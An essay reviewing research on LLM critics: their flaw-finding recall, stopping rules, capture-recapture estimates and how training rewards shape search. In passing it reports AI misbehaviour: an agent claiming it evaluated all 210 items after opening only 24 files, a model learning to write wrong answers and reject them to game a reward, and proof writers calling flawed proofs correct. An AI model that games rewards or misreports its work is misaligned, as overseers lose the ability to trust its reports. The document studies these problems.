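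Companies that use critics on their own code run into the same problem. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet company Cloudflare, describes running several models, including Mythos Preview, on the company's software. Cloudflare found that models asked to find bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not", and that findings hedged with words like "possibly" vastly outnumbered solid ones. *Project Glasswing* gives no figures, so we can't compare Cloudflare's experience with the experimental results.

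Cloudflare tuned its system to over-report so that it would miss fewer flaws, and then gave each finding to a separate agent that tried to disprove it. This agent had a different prompt and could not report findings of its own. Cloudflare says this worked much better than telling one agent to be careful. Mythos Preview also produced fewer hedged findings than earlier models, and could often back up a finding with a program that triggered the bug. An agent told to disprove findings might reject real ones too readily, so it needs testing on real flaws as well as false ones.

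### A test that separates recognition from agreement

A fair measurement needs flawed and repaired versions of the same artifact, and false claims that sound as plausible as the true ones. The easiest way to match the wording is to use the same claim for both versions. For example, "Step 17 divides by *x*, which may be zero" is true of the flawed proof but false of a repaired version that first shows *x* is positive.

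| Artifact | Claim given to the critic | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | The real flaw | Yes |
| Repaired | The same claim | No |
| Flawed | A plausible flaw that isn't there | No |
| Flawed | None | Report the real flaw |
| Repaired | None | Don't report that flaw |

A critic that always agrees passes only the first of the three tests that include a claim. The third test also catches a critic that detects a problem in the proof but accepts any explanation of it. False positives from earlier searches would make good claims for this test because they were plausible enough for a model to report, but experts would have to confirm that they are false.

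Researchers should report the rate of correct answers for each row separately. They can then estimate recognition by subtracting the "yes" rate in the second row from the rate in the first, and estimate search by subtracting the rate of reporting the flaw in the fifth row from the rate in the fourth. The difference between the two estimates measures the gap more fairly than the raw scores do. Given Liu and Gao's results, it would also be worth testing critics with claims that a flawed step is sound.

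Superficial features such as length should not reveal which version has been repaired. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's sample, the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so anyone comparing the two could usually identify it by length alone. Repaired artifacts may also contain other flaws. *From SFT to RL* (2026) therefore marks a report on repaired code as wrong only if it describes the original flaw, and as "unknown" if it describes a different one.

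Liu and Gao's experiment comes closest to this design. It used paired functions, true and false claims about the same operations, and a condition with no claims. But they asked the models to judge the whole function rather than each claim, and they gave the models isolated functions, so the models never had to search a large program for the flaw.

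## How completely critics search, and when a search should stop

The tests on FreeBSD and OpenBSD each involved a single bug, so they could not show what share of an artifact's flaws a critic finds. Measuring that share requires long artifacts with many known flaws, which are usually planted.

### Recall on research papers

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics and pure mathematics. A language model wrote the errors, typically 46 per paper, and another model threw out those that looked like typos or weren't really errors. The planted errors included small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign, as well as false claims, faulty steps in proofs and flawed experiments.

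The researchers compared two ways of reviewing. In a single pass, the model received the whole paper in one prompt and was told to find every issue it could. With a harness called OpenAIReview, the model instead reviewed the paper one passage at a time. Each prompt included the neighbouring passages, a running summary of definitions and claims, and a fixed checklist. The table shows recall on the 24 papers that all six models reviewed.

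| Model | Single pass | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

Every model failed to report many errors in the single pass, although the prompt asked for all of them. With the harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came close to what GPT-5.5 found in one pass.

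The harness changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered most. It gave the model places to look and hypotheses to test, and led it to write more. On a separate set of real papers, GPT-5.5 made about 7 comments on each of the weaker papers in a single pass and about 22 with the harness. Nguyen and colleagues regard this extra output as the harness's main advantage.

For GPT-5.5, the harness raised recall of false claims from 67.0% to 83.3%, but recall of altered formulas only from 45.8% to 47.3%. If going passage by passage makes the model inspect every formula, it inspected most of the formulas it still missed without noticing the error. But some of the altered formulas may not have been fair tests. One of the researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and found that 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. Some of the doubtful ones came from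 faulty edits to numbers in formulas.

Mathematics papers were an exception. GPT-5.5 found 23 of the 29 errors in them (79.3%) in a single pass and 18 (62.1%) with the harness. With so few errors, the difference may well be luck.

All of these models ran with their reasoning mode off, so they could not work through a paper before writing comments. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 would probably find more in a single pass, and the harness might add less. I would therefore treat 59.8% as a low estimate of what the model can do.

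When the researchers pooled the errors that any of the six models had found with the harness, recall rose to 83.3%. Pooling used six reviews instead of one, and six reviews by GPT-5.5 alone would also have found more errors than its single review did. Still, the pooled result shows that current models can find most of the errors GPT-5.5 missed in one review.

Systems that filter their comments did much worse. One of them, 'coarse, removes duplicates and low-priority comments in an editorial stage. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it found 20.7% of the errors, fewer than the same model found in a single pass. Reviewer3, a commercial system that doesn't disclose its model, found 26.5%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that both systems are meant to produce a short list of important comments, not a complete one. This doesn't fully explain the result for 'coarse, because with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it wrote about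 19 comments on each of the weaker real papers, compared with 14 for OpenAIReview.

A programmer can find a filtered list of comments useful without being able to tell how many defects it leaves out. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing code changes, found that 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist were useful, but that the tool caught only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems in that benchmark caught about a third.

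### Short lists

A critic that reports only a few flaws may have stopped searching early or found nothing else. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 713 papers, each with one planted error that undermined a central claim. They asked each model for up to ten suspicious excerpts, with the most serious first.

| Model | Median number of excerpts | Error in top 3 | Error in top 10 |
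|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 9 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 4 or 5 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The low scores are partly by design. The researchers had GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro write each error, then discarded it if the same model could find it again. All five models are also at least a year old.

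Recall rose closely with the number of excerpts a model listed. Dividing each model's score by its average number of excerpts gives one hit for every 19 to 25 excerpts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing slightly better per excerpt than GPT 5. Within the top three excerpts, the two models were only 3.5 points apart, so most of GPT 5's lead came from excerpts further down its list.

This is what we would expect if Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped too early. But Xi and colleagues suggest that a model lists fewer than ten errors when it can't detect that many. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had no other candidates, or it may have left some out as too doubtful. The prompt set ten as a maximum, so a list of four was acceptable. Because each paper had only one planted error, the experiment couldn't show whether finding one flaw makes a model less likely to find another.

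The evidence is clearer for GPT 5, whose score rose from 30.0% with six excerpts to 39.1% with ten, so it was still finding errors with its later guesses when it reached the limit.

### What repeated passes add

The simplest remedy for an incomplete search is to search again. If a critic has a chance *p* of finding a flaw in one pass, and the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* passes finds it is

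1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* = 0.3, eight passes find 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94% of the flaws.

That calculation assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of them have a 0.55 chance of being found in each pass and the other half have a 0.05 chance. The average is still 0.3, so a single pass finds as many flaws as before, but further passes add much less.

| Passes | All flaws at 0.3 | Half at 0.55, half at 0.05 |
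|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% |
| 8 | 94% | 67% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 78% |

After eight passes, the critic has found nearly all of the easy flaws and about a third of the hard ones. It would need 42 passes to find 94% of all the flaws. For a given average chance of finding a flaw in one pass, repetition is less effective when some flaws are harder to find than others, because later passes often find the easy flaws again.

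Real differences in how easy flaws are to find can be more extreme. Park and colleagues removed a necessary step from each of 50 chains of moral reasoning and ran the same check five times on each chain. The average call found 28.4% of the omissions. If every omission had been equally easy to find, five calls would together have found about 81% of them, but they found only 42%. On average, each omission that was found turned up in roughly two thirds of its calls, so more calls of the same kind would probably have added little.

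### Whether a second model helps

A different model might have different blind spots. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Tae-Eun Song (2026) tested this with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. (This is not the Song of *Mind the Gap*.) Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30, and each contained five planted errors, 150 in total.

| Pair of reviews | Errors found by either |
|---|---|
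| Opus 4.6 twice, in the conversation where it wrote the work | 53 (35.3%) |
| Opus 4.6 twice, in fresh sessions | 64 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in fresh sessions | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair did best, but perhaps only because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors for which Song could make the comparison, and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance.

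The two models also tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 together instead of 85. Still, sessions with different models overlapped less than sessions with the same model, sharing 37% to 46% of the errors that either had found, compared with 52% to 62%.

The exact numbers are uncertain for several reasons. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors, and it could credit a review that named the right line but made the wrong complaint. Song did not check the program's matches by hand and could not verify the records of Opus 4.6's reviews against the model's raw output. Opus 4.6's results also varied a lot between runs, from 29 errors to 56, and the pairing in the table is one of the more favourable ones.

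### Flaws with no location

Even the best models had trouble finding the omissions in Park and colleagues' chains. Across the six models tested, detection rates ranged from 30% to 68% for omissions, 50% to 88% for invented details and 70% to 94% for contradictions. People also had trouble with omissions. They reported an error in 39% of the chains with an omission, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 15.5% of sound chains.

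A critic may notice a contradiction if it carefully reads both of the conflicting statements. To find an omission, such as a missing case in a proof, it has to work out what the proof should contain and then notice that it isn't there. A harness can direct the model to every passage in the proof, but the missing case isn't in any of them.

Some omissions may also be harmless, because writers routinely skip steps that readers can fill in. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. This makes omissions harder to score as well as to find.

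Song's results for missing functionality agree with this. Individual reviews found 14% to 21% of these errors, compared with 35% to 58% of factual errors. Most of the reviewers in that comparison had also seen the original request for the work, so they might have been able to work out what was missing, although Song doesn't establish that the request mentioned every missing feature.

Asking specifically about missing premises helps, but in Park and colleagues' test it also led the model to object to half of the sound chains. A better approach might be to have the critic list what a complete proof needs before reading the proof, and then check for each item. For a proof by cases, it would list the cases. The critic would then answer several specific questions instead of making one vague search, although it could still leave something off its list.

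### Estimating how many flaws remain

When nobody knows how many flaws an artifact has, the overlap between two reviews gives a clue. Ecologists use the same idea to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, gives the formula for this *capture-recapture* method and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections:

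N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of flaws the two reviewers found, *m* is the number both found, and *N* is the estimated total.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The two reviewers found 16 different flaws between them, so about 4 are still unfound.

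If the reviewers find no flaws in common, *m* is zero and the formula gives no estimate. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. With 5 shared flaws instead of 6, the estimate in the example rises from 20 to 24.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because they make the estimate too low. Two reviewers who both notice the easy flaws will overlap heavily, and a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many flaws remain. Song's data contain 150 planted errors, of which Opus 4.6 found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 102 errors, with about 17 still to be found, but the two models had missed 65.

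Two reviews by Opus 4.6 would have given an even worse estimate, between 51 and about 77 depending on which two of its three runs were used. A low estimate from two runs of one model is therefore weak evidence that an artifact is nearly free of flaws.

False positives usually have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If two of the first reviewer's 12 flaws and two of the second's 10 are not real, and the reviewers share none of these mistakes, the correct calculation is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13 instead of 20. Someone therefore has to check the reported flaws before using the formula. The two errors can also cancel out, so a plausible estimate may be right by accident.

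### When another pass is worth its cost

A critic can't wait until it has found every flaw, because it has no way of knowing when that is. A more practical rule is to run another pass as long as it is likely to be worth more than it costs:

v × R > c + f × F

*R* is the expected number of new real flaws and *v* is the value of finding one. *F* is the expected number of new false positives and *f* is the cost of dealing with one. *c* is the cost of running the pass.

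Suppose that finding a real flaw saves two hours of later work. Each pass adds five false positives that take ten minutes each to dismiss, and the computing costs as much money as ten minutes of someone's work. A pass therefore uses the equivalent of an hour's work, so it is worth running if it should find at least half a new flaw on average.

If a paper has 20 flaws and each has a 0.3 chance of being found on each pass, the seventh pass finds 0.71 new flaws on average and the eighth finds 0.49. By this rule, the search should stop after seven passes, when about 1.6 flaws remain. If half of the flaws instead have a 0.55 chance and half have a 0.05 chance, the search should stop after five passes, when about 7.9 remain.

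In both cases the search stops when new flaws become rare, but in the second case the paper still has many. Meeting the stopping rule therefore doesn't show that the paper is sound. A harness that stops for this reason should report that further passes were not worth running, rather than that no flaws remain. Before stopping, it could also try a different model or prompt, which might find flaws that the first critic keeps missing.

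The value of a flaw also matters a lot. If each flaw were worth 20 hours instead of two, a pass would be worthwhile if it found a twentieth of a flaw on average. The rule would then justify 45 passes in the second case and leave about one flaw unfound, provided false positives kept arriving at the same rate.

To use the rule, we need to estimate *R*. After *k* fresh passes with the same model and prompt, we can count the real flaws that only one pass found and divide by *k*. This gives the average number of new flaws that the last pass would add if the passes were in random order, because each of those flaws would have a one in *k* chance of coming from the last pass. If there are four real flaws that only one pass found after five passes, the last pass added 0.8 on average, and the next should add somewhat less.

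This estimate doesn't depend on all flaws being equally easy to find, so it is safer than capture-recapture for deciding whether to continue. But it is too high after only two or three passes, and it doesn't cover flaws that the critic will never find. The same count for false positives gives an estimate of *F*.

False positives can easily be a bigger burden than the computing. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which further checks by language models rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, possibly including some real flaws. Nguyen and colleagues had a model classify the 283 OpenAIReview comments that users had marked down, and false positives were the largest group, at 38.5%.

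If a critic can recognise real flaws reliably, it is better to check each reported flaw separately, however many passes reported it, than to keep only those reported by at least two passes. Requiring two reports reduces false positives, but it also removes real flaws that are hard to find. If each pass has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, eight passes have a 34% chance of finding it at least once but only a 6% chance of finding it at least twice.

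A critic's statement that it has finished is poor evidence that the search should stop. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Gemini 3.1 Pro prepared a plan for a software team from a collection of 519 files. It opened 24 of them and reported none of the three planted problems, two of which were in files it never opened. It wrote in its summary that it had evaluated all 210 items in the team's index of outstanding work. A harness can record which files an agent opens, and it should not count a pass as complete if the agent left most files unopened.

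### Finding one flaw and missing the next

People who find one target in an image are more likely to miss the others. Researchers first called this *satisfaction of search*, as if the searcher were satisfied and stopped looking. Many now prefer *subsequent search misses*, which doesn't assume a cause. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) reports that the effect appears in laboratory tests, radiology and baggage screening, and that it may arise partly because remembering the first target uses up working memory.

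A critic of this kind would do well on tests with one planted flaw and badly on real work that has several flaws. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a pattern that looks similar. When models audited financial decision records containing two rule violations, they reported exactly one in 62% to 100% of tasks and both in at most a third.

Differences in difficulty could explain these shares without satisfaction of search. If a model had the same independent chance *p* of finding each of two violations, it would find exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The shares are higher than that, but some violations required checking a single record, while others required comparing records or redoing a calculation. A model that always found the easy violation and never the hard one would report exactly one every time, even if finding the first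 had no effect on its search for the second. To show satisfaction of search, researchers need to find that models miss the hard violation more often when an easy one is present than when the hard one is alone.

Wick looked for the effect in images. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to count the Ts in images that contained one to four of them among up to 31 Ls. A model that stopped after finding one or two Ts would report too few. Claude gave the exact number in 96.7% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%, and neither showed a significant tendency to undercount. Both used more reasoning tokens when there were more Ts or more letters overall. On the most crowded images, GPT-5.5 used over a thousand tokens per trial, about ten times as many as Claude.

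This is good evidence that finding one target doesn't always stop a model from finding others. It is weaker evidence about critics, because the models were asked to count the Ts, which required them to keep looking after they found one. The Ts were also identical, whereas a proof might contain different kinds of flaws, such as a wrong sign and a missing case. Wick collected no new data from people on the counting task, so the comparison with human searchers rests on earlier studies of different tasks.

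Another of Wick's experiments is closer to the problem of deciding that nothing is left to find. People usually search longer before concluding that a target is absent, because they have to check more of the image. The models did the opposite when the target was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. For each extra letter in the image, GPT-5.5 spent about 5 more tokens if the target was present and about 3 if it was absent. Wick suggests that the models may use their reasoning to confirm a target they have found, and stop early when they answer "no". But with only black Ts and Ls, GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern, spending 3.8 extra tokens per letter when the T was present and 12.5 when it was absent.

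Stopping early did not always matter, since Claude often answered correctly with almost no visible reasoning. But when asked whether any bar was tilted in an image where all were vertical, Claude was right in only 51 of 100 trials. GPT-5.5 was right in all 100, and used far more tokens on these images than when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Claude was free to decide how much to reason, so it may have been able to do the task but answered after too little reasoning.

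## Search as a policy learned in training

The decision to stop is part of a critic's search policy, along with the choice of where to look and what to check. At each point in a review, the policy gives a probability to every possible next move. If *h* is the history so far (the instructions, what the critic has read, the checks it has made and the flaws it has found), then

π(stop | h) + Σ π(place, check | h) = 1

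where the sum covers every combination of a place and a check. Suppose a critic has read 12 steps of a 40-step proof and found a wrong sign in step 9. Its policy might give a 30% chance to stopping, 40% to checking the algebra in step 13, 20% to checking whether the wrong sign affects step 10, and 10% to everything else.

In a language model, the probabilities follow from those it gives to the next word, which may begin a sentence about step 13 or a concluding sentence, for example. The model does not store them as a list.

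Small differences in the chance of stopping compound over a long artifact. A critic with a 1% chance of stopping after each step reaches the last step of a 40-step artifact about 68% of the time. With a 5% chance, that falls to about 14%.

A poor search policy can also look like a lack of ability. A critic that reads every step but never checks for missing cases will miss them on a recall test, even if it would do the check well when prompted.

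### How a reward shapes the search

Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeek's verifier with a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several analyses of the same proof and each receives a reward. Training makes the analyses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each reward is for a whole analysis, so training strengthens the habit of looking further for flaws only if the analyses that did so tended to score better.

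A critic whose reward depends on its verdict, like DeepSeek's verifier, gets no extra reward for finding more flaws after the first fatal one. Penalising length or false positives then encourages a shorter analysis, whereas rewarding each confirmed flaw encourages a longer one.

For example, suppose a critic checks a 40-step proof, starting with the most suspicious steps. Each of the ten most suspicious steps has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw, each of the next ten has an 8% chance, and each of the other 20 has a 2% chance, so the proof has 3.2 fatal flaws on average. The critic notices every flaw in the steps it checks, and loses 0.01 points per check as a length penalty.

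Under a verdict reward, the critic earns 1 point for a correct verdict, but a verdict of "flawed" counts as correct only if the critic names a real flaw. Once it has found one, it should stop, because further checks lose points and earn none. Until then it should continue, because checking even the least suspicious step has a 2% chance of turning a wrong verdict into a right one, an expected gain of 0.02 points.

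Suppose instead that the critic earns 0.2 points for each real flaw. A check is worth making if the chance of a flaw is above 5%, since 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The critic should check the first 20 steps and then stop, however many flaws it has found.

Suppose the rule also deducts 0.25 points for each false positive, and 4% of the critic's checks produce one. This deducts another 0.01 points per check on average, so only steps with more than a 10% chance of a flaw are worth checking.

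| Reward | Best time to stop | Steps checked, on average | Flaws found, out of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | At the first flaw | 6 | 0.97 |
| Each real flaw | After 20 steps | 20 | 2.8 |
| Each real flaw, with a penalty for false positives | After 10 steps | 10 | 2.0 |

The critic has the same ability in every row, though the first row does not account for false positives. The verdict reward also leads the critic to check all 40 steps of a sound proof but usually stop within the first ten steps of a flawed one. Someone who saw only its reviews of flawed proofs might think it doesn't search thoroughly.

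*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a real training reward with a similar structure. A small model is given a program and either calls it correct or gives an input meant to make it fail. Calling the program correct earns 0.3 points, even if it has a bug. A valid counterexample earns *r* points, and an invalid one earns nothing. Attempting a counterexample therefore has the higher expected reward only if the chance of success is above 0.3/*r*. A model with a 45% chance should try if *r* is 1, but should call the program correct if *r* is 0.5.

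### Learning verdicts without learning to search

A verdict reward may not teach a model to search. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge answers to mathematics problems, with a reward of 0.7 for each correct verdict. (This is not the Yang who wrote the ErrorBench study.) They point out that random guessing is right half the time, so a critic can earn points despite faulty reasoning, as it could with DeepSeek's original reward.

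In one version of the training, the model also wrote the answers it judged, but only the judging earned a reward. The model seems to have learned to write wrong answers and then call them all wrong, which earns the full reward without any search for errors.

Yang and colleagues rewarded better critiques by having the model revise each answer after reading the critique, and adding a reward if the revised answer was right. This improved both judging and problem-solving. Such a reward might encourage a fuller search, since a model may fix an answer with two errors only if the critique identifies both. But a model can also earn the reward by ignoring the critique and solving the problem from scratch.

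*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with an agent that judges programs. When the researchers rewarded only the agent's verdict, its reward rose during training, but its validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. They therefore gave little reward for correctly rejecting a program unless the agent also produced a counterexample that worked when run.

Changing the size of a reward can make a critic stricter without making it search better. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave 0.8 points for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for correctly accepting a right one. To earn the most points, a model should reject an answer if it puts the chance of an error above 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%, compared with 50% if the rewards were equal. After this training, the model accepted fewer of the right answers, but more of the answers it accepted were right.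 Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

*Beyond the Verdict* tested a penalty for accepting faulty programs. The penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.78% to 80.98%, but lowered the share of correct programs that the agent accepted from 76.67% to 62.86%. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change of criterion than a gain in sensitivity. The final system omits the penalty.

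A badly designed reward can also teach a model not to stop. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model learned to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. In one test, the reward gave points for necessary calls and had no penalty for unnecessary ones. The model made an average of 18.33 calls per question, when 3.15 would have been enough, and about half of its calls were repeats. In 97% of attempts it used up its budget without giving an answer. Adding a precision term to the reward prevented this. A critic rewarded only for recall would have the same incentive to keep objecting, although the task in this paper was not criticism.

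### Training a critic on planted bugs

Trainers need to know where the real flaws are to reward a critic for finding each one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by deliberately adding flaws to the code they used to train CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model to critique code. CriticGPT is now very old, but the experiment shows clearly how training can affect when a critic stops searching.

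Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each bug. The researchers asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The researchers suspected this was because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with.

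Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more precise, but its critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to CriticGPT being more conservative and partly to it having had less training. Contractors were instructed to favour accurate, concise critiques without trivial complaints. Their rankings therefore in effect penalised length and false positives, which probably encouraged the caution.

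The researchers then found a way to override CriticGPT's decision to stop. A program removed the marker that ended the critique and added the symbols that start a new quotation from the code, so CriticGPT had to comment on another passage. After four rounds, the program had 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

Raising *m* favours longer critiques, which cover more of the real problems but also include more invented ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes this as balancing how aggressively the critic looks for problems.

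The forced comments made the critiques more complete, so CriticGPT could find more flaws than it reported by default. But stopping early also kept false positives down. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between completeness and false positives would be most useful to readers.

Another approach trains only recognition and uses a harness to direct the search. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness that repeatedly splits a solution in two and asks a model for possible errors in the whole and in every part. A second model, the validator, then judges each proposed error separately. The harness resembles the passage-by-passage one that raised recall in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

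With gpt-oss-120b, the AUROC was 0.90 for judging specific proposed errors and 0.68 for judging whole solutions. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so the difference between them doesn't measure exactly how much a stated error helps. In tests that limited how many valid solutions a method could reject, the harness left people an average of 46% fewer wrong solutions to review than voting among repeated judgements did. Training the validator raised the reduction to 57%.

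Nie and colleagues trained only the validator because each proposed error either invalidates the solution or doesn't, which makes a simple reward possible.

### Models that do not check their own work

A model can have a good policy for reviewing other people's work and a poor one for reviewing its own. DeepSeek's proof writer tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws in them. At that stage, its reward depended only on the quality of the proof. Finding a flaw could increase the reward if the model could repair it, but admitting a flaw it couldn't repair did not.

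Shao and colleagues therefore had the model follow each proof with an analysis of its own work. If the output had the right format, the reward was

R = 0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z

where *R_Y* is the verifier's score for the proof. *R_Z* depends on how close the model's own score was to the verifier's, and on a meta-verification rating of its analysis. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1 point. A fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaws and describes them accurately, and nothing if it claims that the proof is correct.

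After this training, the model could use its own scores to choose the best of 32 proofs, and DeepSeek's verifier scored the chosen proofs significantly higher than the average one. By that measure, the model's self-assessments had become informative. Shao and colleagues do not compare them with earlier ones, so the size of the improvement is unclear. DeepSeek also started each round of training the proof writer from the verifier's weights, so the proof writer probably already had the ability to find the flaws.

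Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this more directly by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals, and the model's answer had been started for it with the claim that the sum was 3. The model ended its answer there, but it corrected the same claim when it appeared in the user's message.

Tsui called the difference a *blind spot* and measured it as

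1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate from errors in users' messages to errors in its own answers, not the share of its own errors that it misses. For example, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in users' messages and 21.3% of those in its own answers would have a blind spot of 64.5%.

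Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. In terms of the search policy, the models were very likely to stop after giving an answer, and "Wait" forced them to write more. The word might also work as a hint that something is wrong. Ruling that out would require checking how often it makes models abandon correct answers.

Tsui attributes this to the training data, which consists mostly of polished answers and rarely shows a mistake followed by its correction. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several training datasets. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

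To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reasoning datasets. The training reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, but the blind spot also shrank on mathematics problems, so the training seems to have taught the model a general habit of checking and correcting, rather than the mathematics needed to do it.

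Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, so the 64.5% is a poor guide to current models that reason before they answer. The result also depends on planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A poor policy explains at least that share of the uncorrected errors. The rest might reflect a lack of ability, or a policy that also fails on other people's work.

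### Stopping too early and too late

The decision to stop searching is easier to observe in agents that work for many steps. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, asked an agent running on GPT-5.5 to improve how an ecosystem model predicts fires. The agent was looking for a better formula, not for flaws. It tended to settle on the first idea that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass, even when told to run several kinds of evaluation.

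The researchers added a separate program that monitored the run, used another model to judge the evidence, and could send the agent back to work. In one run, the program made the agent try combinations of ideas the agent had not considered. In another, it rejected the agent's attempt to stop with a formula whose score differed from the starting score by no more than noise.

This shows that an agent can stop before it runs out of things to try. But the evidence comes from only a few runs, and in the first one the agent kept the original formula even after the extra search. Srinivasan and Paragiri also added a paragraph to the prompt, and the agent still stopped after one pass. That paragraph told the agent to draw on ideas from other fields rather than to search for longer, so it was a weak test of whether a prompt can prevent early stopping.

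Coding agents often have the opposite problem. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step an agent took and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. This let them find the step at which the agent first had a correct solution and count how many more steps it took.

In their main experiments, with two open models on two benchmarks, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct solution. The figure was 36% for GPT-6 Luna and 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5, both newer commercial models. In the settings they examined in detail, 48% to 63% of the extra steps were for verification, such as running tests. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct solution, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

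Many of these extra steps were reasonable, because the agents couldn't see the hidden tests and had to check for themselves that the code worked. The percentages also cover only runs that ended in success. Qwen3-Coder, one of the open models, solved 43.8% of the tasks on one benchmark. In some of the other runs it presumably submitted a wrong solution that more checking might have caught. An agent that kept working after it had solved one task could therefore still stop too early on another.

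These results fit a poorly calibrated policy better than a general lack of effort. A policy that misjudges when another check is worthwhile can make agents stop too early on some tasks and continue too long on others. If agents generally lacked effort, they would stop too early on most tasks and would not spend a third or more of a successful run on further work.

The comparison has limits. The research agent and the coding agents used different models on different tasks, so the two studies don't show both errors in one system. Rerunning the same tests is also easy, and an agent could do it many times while avoiding harder checks. Finally, a model might put effort into programming but not into criticism.

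A user may see a policy as poorly calibrated even though it suits the reward that produced it. If a coding agent earned points only for passing hidden tests, with no penalty for extra steps, it would make sense for it to keep checking. In the 40-step example, stopping at the first flaw earned the most points under the verdict reward but left most of the flaws unfound.

### Whether a good policy is already motivation

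The main objection to this account is that a learned policy may not be an alternative to motivation. Suppose training produced a critic that reliably looked for flaws in every kind of artifact, tried another check when one was inconclusive, returned to steps it had only skimmed, and stopped only when more flaws were unlikely. Most people would call this critic motivated to find flaws, and it is hard to say what a separate "motivation" would add.

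That a critic learned from its reward when to stop searching doesn't show that it lacks motivation, because motives have causes too. A conscientious referee's habits of attention came from upbringing and practice, and we don't conclude from this that the referee has no motive.

On this view, "the critic has a poor search policy" and "the critic is not motivated to search" can describe the same fact, and no experiment could support one over the other. Anyone defending the distinction would have to name an effect that a motive has and a habit lacks, perhaps in situations that training never covered.

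## The argument that failure to search is a failure of motivation

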